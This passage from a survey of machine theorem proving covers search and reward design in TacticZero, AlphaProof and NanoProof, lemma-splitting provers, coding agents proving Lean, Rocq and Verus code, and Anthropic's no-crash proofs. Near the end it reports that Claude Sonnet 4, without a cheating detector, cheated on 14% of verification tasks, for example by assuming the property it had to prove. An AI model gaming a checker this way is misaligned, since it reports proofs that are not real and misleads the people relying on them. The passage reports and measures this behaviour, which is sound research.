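Cosler and colleagues give two reasons for this. A complete run usually lies much deeper in the tree than a contradiction, and these searches seldom finish a branch early, so the network has little to learn from. A penalty for each step could make the first problem worse, because a path that needs 40 steps looks bad until the search reaches its end. Cosler and colleagues suggest a special reward for these properties.

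### Validity and length as measures of progress

The two rewards can encourage opposite mistakes. In the Olympiad example, a penalty of 1 per step would have discouraged the nine useless special cases, but it would also have penalized intermediate steps that a proof needs. One of Kim and Yun's successful examples, from the 1960 Olympiad, requires a proof that x < 45/8. The original model tried to prove this in one step with `nlinarith`, a tactic for inequalities, and failed. The trained model assumed the opposite, derived an intermediate inequality and reached a contradiction. A strong penalty on length might push a model back towards trying the single step, which is penalized less whenever it works.

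Neither study tested whether its reward tracks how close an unfinished proof is to completion. In *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*, Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for proofs about chip designs. A language model writes helper assertions, or intermediate facts about the chip, until an automatic engine can prove the target property. They point out that adding helpers doesn't necessarily bring the proof closer to completion, and the same is true of adding valid tactics in Lean.

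Ding and colleagues measure progress by comparing the model's helpers with a finished proof of the same property. Their measure takes the model's helpers as given and counts how many of the finished proof's helpers the engine still can't prove, giving more weight to those that depend on long chains of other helpers. To test it, they paired runs that eventually succeeded with runs that never did, and checked which run scored higher at the same point. The measure ranked the successful run higher in 76% of pairs. Two simpler measures did so in 62% and 61% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. One of these was the number of clock cycles for which the engine could rule out a failure.

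Ding and colleagues then used the measure to select runs for training a model with 27 billion parameters, and the share of properties it proved rose from 22.8% to 32.7%. They didn't train a second model only on fully successful runs, so we don't know how much the progress measure contributed to this gain. The measure also requires a finished proof to compare with, so it can help train a model on properties that someone has already proved, but it can't guide the search for a proof that nobody has found.

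## AlphaProof and NanoProof: tactics written as text

TacticZero picks its tactics from a list of nine, and its arguments from lists of earlier theorems and variables. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, a language model instead reads the open goal and writes the next tactic as text, including its arguments. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. *NanoProof*, from October 2026, describes an open system that follows the same design at a tiny fraction of the cost.

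### Arguments without a list

Hubert and colleagues give `let p := minFac (n! + 1)` as one example of a tactic. It gives the name p to the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, which is the key step in Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. TacticZero could not have produced this tactic, because the only terms it can use are variables that already occur in the goal.

A proof in Hubert and colleagues' supplement shows how much of an idea can sit in the arguments. The problem, from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), gives four numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and asks for a proof that

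(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof's proof has two tactics. The first uses Mathlib's inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means, with a, b, c and d as both the four weights and the four values. This gives an upper bound of a² + b² + c² + d² on aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ, which removes the variable exponents. The second tactic, `nlinarith`, proves the remaining inequality using facts about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. None of those four terms occurs in the problem. Some of the arguments to the tactics contain small proofs, such as `(by linarith : 0 ≤ a)`.

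Writing tactics as text therefore removes the limit on terms. Lean's `have` tactic can introduce any statement, so the system can also state intermediate facts, which none of TacticZero's nine tactics could express. But the space of actions becomes much larger. NanoProof's tactics can be up to 24 tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,441, which allows about 10¹¹³ different strings. Nearly all are nonsense, so the network needs a lot of training before it can write anything Lean accepts.

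Selecting premises has also become harder in one respect. AlphaProof's network receives only the goal and its hypotheses, so it has to produce the exact names of library theorems from what it learned in training. TacticZero and DeepHOL score every available theorem, so they can pick one that was newly added. The difference matters little for competition problems, which draw on a fixed library, but a software project has hundreds of its own lemmas that no network was trained on. Other systems have restored premise selection by letting the prover look up lemmas. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces a line of provers that retrieve relevant lemmas during the search, and the agents in *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) can query a search tool for Mathlib.

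### How the tree values joint subgoals

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. For each goal, it generates six candidate tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. Lean runs the candidates. The search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state, so a bad tactic only wastes some computing time. In TacticZero, a failed tactic uses up one of the 50 steps and incurs a penalty.

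Every tactic has a reward of −1, so the value of a goal is minus the number of tactics still needed. If a tactic splits the goal into independent subgoals, the search must prove all of them. Their joint value is the lowest of their values, so only the longest branch affects it.

Suppose that two tactics apply to a goal, and the estimates for their subgoals are as follows:

```
goal
├── tactic A
│   ├── subgoal A1: 2 more tactics
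│   └── subgoal A2: 6 more tactics
└── tactic B
    ├── subgoal B1: 5 more tactics
    └── subgoal B2: 5 more tactics
```

| | Tactic A | Tactic B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value of the subgoals in AlphaProof | −6 | −5 |
| Value of the goal, counting the tactic itself | −7 | −6 |
| Sum of the subgoals' values | −8 | −10 |
| Tactics in the finished proof | 9 | 11 |

AlphaProof ranks tactic B higher, although B leads to the longer proof. TacticZero adds up the scores of the goals in a fringe, so it would rank tactic A higher if these numbers were its scores. Extra goals can't improve a state's rating under AlphaProof's rule, though they can under TacticZero's sum when scores are positive. But, like the search for Tamarin, AlphaProof's rule hardly discourages extra goals.

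Hubert and colleagues call the sum the more natural choice. They chose the minimum because it encourages the agent to split goals into parts of similar difficulty, but they report no comparison of the two. The better rule probably depends on whether the aim is to save time or money. If many processors work on the subgoals at once, the longest branch determines how long the proof takes, but the total cost depends on all the branches. Jain and colleagues wanted to minimize the cost of a proof, so their search adds up the costs of the subgoals. With a budget of $3 per problem, it solved 96.3% of 80 university competition problems, compared with 80.0% for an agent working in a single long conversation. They did not try the minimum, so this result doesn't show which rule is better.

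To choose a tactic, AlphaProof uses a formula much like TacticToe's and takes the tactic with the largest

Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n), where Q = 0.99^(steps left − 1)

N is the total number of visits to all the tactics at this goal, and n is the number of visits to the tactic being scored. In the example, Q is 0.951 for tactic B and 0.941 for tactic A. The factor c grows slowly with the number of visits. AlphaProof computes the prior p from the 200th root of the probability that the network gave the tactic. Taking the root turns 0.5 into 0.997 and 0.001 into 0.966, so the six candidates start out almost equal. The network therefore influences the search mainly through the tactics it writes and its estimates of the steps left, and its ranking of the tactics has little effect.

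Among joint subgoals, AlphaProof's search uses 1 − Q instead of Q, so it favours the subgoal that looks hardest. This can expose an unprovable subgoal early. TacticZero, by contrast, always takes the first goal. With AlphaProof's published settings, the preference is mild. If the estimates for A1 and A2 stayed the same and neither was proved, about 55 of the first 100 visits would go to A2 and 45 to A1. The search stops visiting a subgoal once it has proved it.

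### From 300 billion tokens to 80 million statements

Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof in stages. They report most of the compute in TPU-days. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

| Stage | Material | TPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | – |
| Fine-tuning on human proofs | 300,000 pairs of a state and the tactic applied to it, from Mathlib | 10 |
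| Translating problems into Lean | 1 million problems in ordinary language, which became 80 million Lean statements | 100,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | The 80 million statements and about 3,500 that people had formalized | 80,000 |

The third stage exists because people have formalized far too few problems to practise on. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated problems into formal statements. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, its translations were right 60% of the time, and only a third of the time in combinatorics. The errors do less harm than one might expect, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that is either provable or not. AlphaProof spends half of its attempts trying to disprove statements, and it never retries one it has disproved.

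A program called the matchmaker selects the statements AlphaProof practises on. It gives a weight of 1 to statements that AlphaProof proves on some attempts but not others, 0.1 to those it keeps failing to prove or disprove, and 0.001 to those it proves every time. TacticZero's larger reward for rarely proved theorems has a similar purpose, but it changes how much the agent learns from a proof, not how often it attempts the theorem.

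AlphaProof's learning step, which doesn't use REINFORCE, resembles DeepHOL's more than TacticZero's. Its network learns to imitate the tactics in the proofs and disproofs that the search has found, mixed with 10% human examples, and to predict how many steps each goal in them took. It learns nothing from failed attempts, so a long run of valid but pointless tactics earns no credit. This removes the loopholes in TacticZero's step rewards. AlphaProof can do without step rewards because it starts from a network that already imitates human tactics, so it finds enough proofs to learn from.

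The network learns to estimate the number of remaining steps only from goals that turned out to be provable, so its training includes no unprovable ones. Its output is closer to the length of a proof, if one exists, than to the chance of finding one, and it may predict a short proof for a false subgoal. Gauthier's network for TacticToe was trained on both proved and unproved goals, with the aim of telling them apart.

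### Training on variants of one problem

On the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it has seen the problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the target problem in Lean, guided by examples from a set of 791 problem-variant pairs. These variants are special cases, generalizations, lemmas that might help, and analogous problems. Simple programs add more by altering the hypotheses or the goal. The most promising variants seed further rounds, and the process yields hundreds of thousands of statements for a single target. A copy of AlphaProof then runs the usual training loop on the target and its variants until it proves the target or the budget runs out.

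The table shows the percentage of problems solved for different amounts of computation per problem. The middle column covers 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, and the last covers 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | MiniF2F test | Past IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
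| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Training on variants seems to raise scores by more than the extra computation alone would. From the first row to the second, the computation grows 360-fold and the IMO score rises by 10.5 points, or about 4 points for every factor of ten. At that rate, another factor of 1,000 would have added about 12 points, while training on variants added 14.6. For Putnam, the same calculation gives 13.5 points, compared with an actual gain of 16.7. The advantage of training on variants is probably larger than these differences, since returns from search tend to shrink, but the table has no row for search alone with 500 TPU-days.

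It also takes an enormous amount of compute. At 500 TPU-days per problem, the 258 IMO problems would take 129,000 TPU-days, more than all of the main reinforcement learning. The gains were uneven across subjects. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

### The 2024 olympiad

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. The two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, which would have earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold. According to Hubert and colleagues, no AI system had reached medal level before.

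Unlike the contestants, AlphaProof worked from problems that experts had translated into Lean by hand, and it trained on variants for two to three days to find each of its three solutions. Some problems, such as "find all functions with this property", ask for an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers and AlphaProof tried to disprove each one in a ten-minute search. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems.

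Other systems soon did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Aristotle as reaching gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. Aristotle combines a trained tree search with reasoning in ordinary language.

### NanoProof and the small-scale version

Google DeepMind did not release AlphaProof's code or training data. A university group in Prague rebuilt the design from open materials and reported the results in *NanoProof*.

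| | NanoProof | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining text | 10 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| Steps from human proofs | 258,000 | 300,000 |
| Machine-formalized statements | 96,967 | 80 million |
| MiniF2F test | 50.8% | 96.3% to 99.6% |

Both systems used the same corrected version of MiniF2F. For its score, NanoProof was allowed 16 attempts per problem, each with 512 rounds of search. The two systems had almost the same amount of human-written proof to learn from, so the gap must come mostly from differences in network size and pretraining, and from AlphaProof having about 800 times as many statements to practise on. NanoProof is not strong enough for IMO or Putnam problems.

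NanoProof's supervised training took 16 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips, and its reinforcement learning took another 45 hours on four AMD accelerators. By NanoProof's own rough estimate, AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computation in total, or 17,000 times as much counting only its main reinforcement learning. The figure for NanoProof excludes the computation needed to formalize its statements, which came already formalized from a public dataset. Two earlier systems of this kind scored lower with more computation. HyperTree Proof Search used about 90 times as much as NanoProof, and ABEL, which extends it to Lean 4, about 7 times.

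The small budget made the details of the search more important. AlphaProof writes a second batch of six tactics for a goal only after about 2,150 visits. NanoProof's 512 rounds could never reach that number, so its settings allow a second batch after 47 visits. The network also tends to write the same tactic several times. In one run, duplicates reduced the number of options at 32% of the nodes. NanoProof therefore limits how many candidates may begin with the same token, which raised the score on MiniF2F's validation half by 2.0 points in searches of 16 rounds.

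That is the only technique with a proper ablation. For two others, there are figures on how often they applied but not on whether they helped. The search rejects any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the same path, which removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics. A pruning step deletes redundant tactics from finished proofs so that the network doesn't learn to imitate them, and it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. One proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) went from 30 tactics to three. Most of the 30 rewrote the equation back and forth. A reward of −1 per tactic did not prevent this, because the search stops at the first proof it finds, however long.

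On validation problems, NanoProof's search also found 12 wrong proofs that passed the check. It ran its tactics through Lean REPL, a program that at the time did not have the kernel check each step. In training, every such proof would have become an example to imitate. NanoProof now has the kernel check each new piece of a proof as the search produces it. Like AlphaProof, it also runs every finished proof through Lean again from the start.

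### What remains of TacticZero

Hubert and colleagues mention TacticZero only as related work. They name AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, as their model and credit HyperTree Proof Search for a similar treatment of joint subgoals. But AlphaProof and NanoProof share two of TacticZero's central ideas. First, the search keeps every unfinished attempt and can return to any of them at any time. AlphaProof grows a single tree for the whole proof attempt, whereas AlphaZero commits to a move and then searches again from the new position. Second, they use a learned score for goals that carries over from one theorem to the next. Unlike TacticZero, AlphaProof combines this score with visit counts, so repeated failures can lower a branch's priority during the search.

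AlphaProof drops most of the rest of the earlier designs, including the fixed set of tactics, the lists of candidate arguments, REINFORCE, the rewards for new subgoals and the summed scores. It also relies on human proofs. Its network learns to imitate Mathlib before it attempts any proofs of its own, and human examples stay in the training mix until the end. DeepHOL had shown that a system can learn without human proofs if it can find useful premises, but a network that must write tactics in Lean's syntax has much more to learn before its first successful proof.

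The trained tactic network may be becoming obsolete. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave AlphaProof as a tool to agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their most elaborate agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For one of them, the agent wrote four lemmas and AlphaProof proved three. The agent then broke the fourth into smaller pieces, which AlphaProof also proved. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of the nine problems. A basic agent without AlphaProof, which only wrote Lean and read the error messages, solved all nine, though giving it access to AlphaProof lowered the cost of solving two of them. The name AlphaProof is now used for agents too. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code agents wrote more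 than three million lines of Lean proof about the messaging app Signal.

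## Goedel-Code-Prover and coding agents: proofs about programs

Researchers have tried both specially trained provers and general agents for proofs about programs. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to split a goal into lemmas and prove them. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave whole lemmas to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and let it decide how to prove them.

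### Splitting a goal into lemmas

Each task for Goedel-Code-Prover consists of a Lean program C, a precondition P on its input and a postcondition Q that relates input to output. The goal is to prove that P(x) implies Q(x, C(x)) for every input x. In one example, the program finds the only number that occurs once in a list where all the others occur twice. The proof needs facts about list filtering that appear in neither the program nor its specification. Li and colleagues point out that models have little material for learning such steps, because hardly any text explains in ordinary language how to prove a program correct.

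The model proposes a set of lemmas and a proof of the goal that uses all of them. Lean must accept this proof. A testing tool called quickcheck then tries random inputs on each lemma, and the system discards the proposal if quickcheck finds a counterexample. Without this second check, the system could accept a lemma stating that an empty list has positive length. The goal would follow immediately, but the system would waste time trying to prove a false lemma.

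Splits that pass both checks receive a score based on d(G), the number of logical and program operators in a goal G:

S = max(1 − D / d(G), 0), where D = T × log Σ exp(d(Lᵢ) / T), summed over the lemmas Lᵢ

D is slightly larger than the operator count of the largest lemma, and T controls how much the smaller lemmas add. The goal in the example has 18 operators, and the model splits it into lemmas with 7 and 8. If T is 1, D is 8.31 and the score is 0.54. A third lemma with 8 operators would lower the score only to 0.51. Like AlphaProof's joint value for subgoals, the score depends mostly on the hardest part and hardly penalizes extra parts.

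Counting operators is a crude way to measure difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem takes about as many operators to state as this example. Still, Li and colleagues found that a randomly chosen problem the system solved has a better score than a randomly chosen problem it didn't solve about 90% of the time. But this compares different problems, and easy problems tend to have easy splits, so it doesn't establish that a better score indicates the better of two splits of the same goal.

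The search follows fixed rules. The system always splits the open goal with the most operators, for up to 128 rounds or until it has about 32 open lemmas. It then writes a whole proof for each lemma and revises it up to 128 times using Lean's error messages. It never goes back to splitting, so the run fails if it can't prove even one lemma. Li and colleagues therefore allow 32 independent runs per problem.

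One model with 8 billion parameters does both the splitting and the lemma proofs. It first learned to imitate 281,000 splits and 151,000 lemma proofs that Li and colleagues generated with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They then trained its splitting with GRPO, the method Kim and Yun used, with S as the reward. S is another reward for partial progress, since the model receives it before the lemmas are proved. For the lemma proofs, they had the model imitate successful proofs instead of using a pass-or-fail reward. These included proofs by a larger model when its own attempts failed. Reinforcement learning added only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points, and they had the resources for just one training run.

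Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from three benchmarks, Verina, Clever and AlgoVeri. The best earlier prover in the comparison proved 23.8% with 128 attempts per task, though Li and colleagues did not give the systems equal amounts of computation. Quickcheck found counterexamples to 47 of the 427 goals, so no prover could have proved them. Goedel-Code-Prover proved about 70% of the remaining 380.

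On Verina, Li and colleagues tested how much each part contributed.

| Model that splits the goal | Model that proves the lemmas | Tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |

Adding a splitting stage, using two general models with no special training, produced the largest gain, 35 points. Training for both jobs added another 14 points. Splitting therefore mattered more than training, at least with models from early 2026 that would otherwise have written each proof in one go.

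### Handing over the whole lemma

Kan and colleagues present Aria, a system that runs Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. They deleted the proofs from existing libraries and asked the agent to write new ones. The prompt contains little more than the lemma's name, so the agent has to read the source file to find the statement and anything else it needs. The prover checks each attempt and reports the line that failed, the error and the goal at that point. The agent can retry up to 30 times in the same conversation. It cannot access the internet or the files' version history.

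The main test was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. An expert can need hours or days to prove one of its harder lemmas.

| Library | Lemmas | Proved | Proved at the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, four core modules | 4,257 | all | 79.2% | 28 |
| RustBelt (safety of Rust's standard libraries) | 217 | all | 73% | 13 |
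| reglang (regular languages) | 318 | all | 75.5% | 6 |
| iris-lean (part of Iris in Lean) | 72 | all | 90.3% | 1 |

The earlier learned systems that Kan and colleagues list for Rocq proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their own benchmarks. One of them, Rango, proved barely one in eight of the reglang theorems. The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma. Kan and colleagues used a subscription and do not report a dollar cost.

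Kan and colleagues conclude that a fixed proof strategy is unnecessary and even limiting. Their results leave little doubt that a general agent can write these proofs, but are weaker evidence for the conclusion about strategy, because the baselines are published figures for systems built on other models. They did not run Opus 4.7 inside any of those systems' search procedures.

Human experts had also already split the work into lemmas, which Goedel-Code-Prover had to learn to do. Kan and colleagues' data suggest that this helped a lot. Three Iris files contain 72 small lemmas in the Lean version and 49 larger ones in the Rocq version. The agent proved 90.3% of the small lemmas at the first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the larger ones, and needed 97 seconds per lemma instead of 149. The change of prover may explain some of the difference.

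Memorization is another possible explanation, because the Iris proofs are public. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, the agent's proofs differ from the originals. Nobody had written Lean proofs of the 72 lemmas before, although Rocq proofs of the same mathematics exist.

### Does structure still help?

A fairer test is to give the same model different amounts of structure. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) does this with VeruSAGE-Bench, which has 849 tasks from eight systems written in Rust, including operating systems, a memory allocator and storage software. Developers had already verified these systems with Verus, which differs from Lean and Rocq in that the user adds intermediate assertions and references to lemmas, and an automatic solver completes the proof.

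In the plain setup, a general coding agent received a short prompt, Verus and its standard library, and a program that detects cheating. In the structured setup, a planning step chose one of many specialized helpers, such as one for induction or one for bit arithmetic, and each helper worked on one error at a time.

| Model | Plain agent | Structured agent |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 55% |
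| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |

Structure helped the two weaker models and held back the two stronger ones. One reason is that o4-mini, working as a plain agent, left syntax errors in 38% of its final proofs, compared with 0.9% for Sonnet 4.5. The stronger models lost time when structure made them work in small steps. On one task, the structured version of Sonnet 4.5 found the proof only after its 20-minute limit had passed, while the plain version needed two and a half minutes. The plain version of Sonnet 4.5 scored 14 points higher overall, but it cost $5.61 per task, compared with $1.47 for the structured version.

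*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis by Leo Yao, tests search more directly. GPT-5.4 had to write both a program and its proof for 423 specifications in Lean, using at most 50 model calls for each. It solved 95.0% as a plain agent working in one long conversation, and 88.2% with the best tree search. In that search, a parent agent chose which earlier attempt to continue and advised the subagents that continued it.

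The search did better than the plain agent on the 62 hardest tasks, which involve arithmetic on very large numbers, but only with a small token budget. After about 101,000 tokens per task, the search had solved 52% of them, while the plain agent had solved 32% after 94,000. By the end, the plain agent had solved 87% and the search 73%. Yao suggests that the parent agent finds a promising approach sooner but then interrupts the long run of small corrections that the hardest proofs need.

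Yao's first design did much worse, at 67.8%. Its tree stored partial proofs, much like TacticZero's fringes, so each new subagent received the open goals but not the library searches and error messages from previous subagents. The subagents spent most of their turns repeating those searches. Later versions stored the whole conversation at each node and gave subagents more turns.

Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCoder*, also found that agents work better with fewer outside restrictions on the model. They compared their agent, ProofCoder, with AutoRocq, an earlier agent that restricts when the model may use each tool. The test used 280 lemmas about C programs, 80 of them from Linux kernel code. Nobody knows how many of the 280 are provable. With GPT-6 Sol as the model, ProofCoder proved 60% and AutoRocq 47%. On the 200 lemmas from outside the kernel, ProofCoder cost 8 cents per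 lemma and AutoRocq 18 cents.

The ProofCoder agent relies heavily on being able to keep the good part of a proof after an error and rewrite the rest. When Afonso and colleagues forced it to start again from the beginning, it proved 105 lemmas instead of 168. When they removed the written reasoning before each action, it proved 156. Writing one tactic at a time worked almost as well as writing whole proofs, with 165 lemmas proved.

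Kan and colleagues' claim therefore holds for fixed proof strategies when the model is strong and has a large budget, but it doesn't extend to scaffolding in general. Aria itself stops tactics that run for more than 300 seconds, rejects placeholder proofs and starts a new conversation after at most six lemmas. In Yang and colleagues' tests, access to the standard library and the cheating detector let GPT-5 prove 26% more tasks and Sonnet 4.5 9% more. Without the detector, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, for example by assuming the property it was supposed to prove.

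### Where the choices happen now

In an example from ProofCoder, one model now makes all the choices that TacticZero divided among several networks. A loop in a C program has reached position i of an array. The agent can assume that every element before position i is a valid 32-bit integer and that element i is too. It has to prove the same for any position i₁ ≤ i.

The agent first applied the fact about earlier elements directly. This left the subgoal i₁ < i, which doesn't follow from i₁ ≤ i. The agent wrote that it needed to treat i₁ = i separately, went back to before the failed step, and entered `assert (i1 < i \/ i1 = i)`. Applying the fact then worked for the first case. For the second, the agent looked up the definition of a valid 32-bit integer in Rocq and unfolded it, which let an arithmetic tactic finish the proof.

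The assertion is an intermediate statement of a kind TacticZero could not write. AutoRocq found the same two cases but never unfolded the definition, and it ran out of tokens while rewriting other parts of the goal.

| Choice | TacticZero | Goedel-Code-Prover | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which goal to work on | Learned scores for fringes, then always the first goal | The goal with the most operators | The model's own plan |
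| How to split a goal | By applying one of nine tactics | The model writes lemmas | The model writes lemmas or case splits |
| Which tactic | A network scores nine options | The model writes a whole proof | The model writes or edits the proof |
| Which arguments | A network picks from a list | Part of the written proof | The model searches the library and reads source files |
| When to go back | Random choice of an older fringe | When a check fails | The model picks the line to restart from |

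Agents now choose arguments largely by looking them up. In Yao's tests, GPT-5.4 made about 17 library searches per task in its first ten turns and submitted only three or four proofs. It could search in ordinary language or by the form of a statement. Kan and colleagues report that their agent often began by finding similar lemmas nearby and adapting their proofs. TacticToe similarly looked up the nearest goals in its database, but it could reuse only single tactics.

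Planning can also involve many copies of a model. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which uses Claude Fable 5 without further training. An agent can start subagents to try different approaches or prove lemmas, and they can start their own. The parent reads their results to decide what to pursue, whereas AlphaProof uses visit counts and estimated values. The hardest proofs used more than 300 subagents. Each subagent returns only its result, so failed attempts don't fill up the parent's context. An agent can also save context by having Lean try several tactics at once and return only one that works. In one example, the successful tactic took about 30 tokens, while the full record of the attempts took about 30,000.

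### What current systems can prove

Competition mathematics is one measure of what current systems can do. Ganguly and colleagues report that EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition, and all twelve from the 2025 contest. It also proved all six problems from the 2026 IMO, whereas AlphaProof proved three at the 2024 IMO. Fable 5 may have seen informal solutions to some of these problems in training, but Lean's kernel checked every proof.

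Agents often write longer proofs than necessary. On the VeruSAGE tasks it solved, Sonnet 4.5 added a median of 24 lines of proof, compared with 9 for the human experts.

Older benchmarks for program proofs are now nearly useless for comparing the best systems. In October 2026, seven months after Goedel-Code-Prover, Ganguly and colleagues reported that EasyProver had proved or disproved all 189 Verina tasks and all 77 AlgoVeri tasks. They did not test EasyProver's model, Fable 5, without the subagents, so the result doesn't show how much the subagents contributed.

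They then built a harder test called Aegis. A model writes Rust solutions to programming puzzles, Aeneas translates them into Lean, and another agent writes statements about the translated code. Unlike Myreen's compiler model, the translation keeps the fixed width of machine numbers, so a proof often has to rule out overflow even where overflow would never affect the answer. The proof must also deal with array bounds and the many small functions that the translation creates from a loop.

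EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements. The rate was 84.1% for statements about edge cases but 31.0% for explicit contracts, which set out what a function requires and guarantees. EasyProver had a limit of 30 minutes per statement. Aria spent almost six hours on its slowest lemma, so a longer limit might raise EasyProver's score considerably. Some of the unproved statements may also be false.

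VeruSAGE-Bench gives a better idea of what is hard in real systems. A competition problem usually takes a few sentences to state, while a VeruSAGE task comes with 496 lines of specification on average. The average is 2,037 lines for Anvil Controller, which manages groups of programs on a computer cluster. Sonnet 4.5 proved only 37% of the Anvil Controller tasks, with or without the structured setup. The benchmark's scores come from 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

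Many of the failed Anvil proofs needed an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and each step adds 2, and we want to prove that it never reaches 7. "The counter is not 7" is true at every step but isn't inductive, because a counter at 5 satisfies it and would reach 7 next. The proof needs the stronger property that the counter is even. In a real controller, the right property may involve many parts of the system, and neither the code nor the specification states it.

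In another project, an operating system's page table, the developers had hidden some definitions and provided lemmas about them instead. Sonnet 4.5 often insisted that it needed the definitions, although the lemmas were enough.

Sonnet 4.5 did much better when a person had started the proof. Yang and colleagues found 17 functions in an unfinished operating system whose developers had written most of the proof but left one or two steps as assumptions. The model completed 16 of these proofs, but only six when it started from nothing. Experts had also written the specification for each function in the benchmark tasks. Yang and colleagues have no evidence that the models can turn a goal for a whole system into the right specification for every function in it.

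## Claude and Theorem: proofs that compiled libraries do not crash

The microkernel seL4 is the best-known example of how much work verification took before language models could write proofs. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the machine. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of C.

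In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification much cheaper. Kleppmann also expected verification to become more necessary, because somebody has to check all the code that AI writes. If AI could prove its code correct, Kleppmann would prefer that code to handwritten code.

Ten months later, the AI company Anthropic published results from a project with Theorem, a verification start-up. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the work took a few weeks.

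### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Verification normally starts with a specification, but few open-source libraries have a formal one, so Anthropic and Theorem reused fuzz tests instead. Fuzzing means running a program on vast numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that reads JSON, a common data format, the entry point might give the bytes to the parser and then free the memory.

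The program passes the test if nothing goes wrong, which translates directly into a statement about the compiled program:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally

A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of an array) and no failed assertion (a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false).

The theorem covers far more inputs than any test could. A fuzzer that runs a million inputs per second tests about 3 × 10¹³ in a year, and there are nine times as many inputs exactly six bytes long. Fuzzers do better than this suggests, because they favour inputs that reach new parts of the code. But they can still miss a bug for years if only an unusual combination of bytes triggers it.

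Suppose a file format stores the length of a name, k, in the first byte and the name itself in the next k bytes. A program reads the name in a loop from an input of n bytes. To rule out a memory error, Claude has to prove that every position the loop reads lies inside the input, which requires k < n. Claude can use k ≤ 255, because k fits in one byte, but nothing in the program relates k to n. No tactic will close the goal k < n, because it is false for some inputs. If the input is the single byte 5, for example, the program tries to read five bytes that aren't there.

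A programmer would fix this with a line that rejects the input unless k < n. After that line, k < n is an assumption and the goal is trivial.

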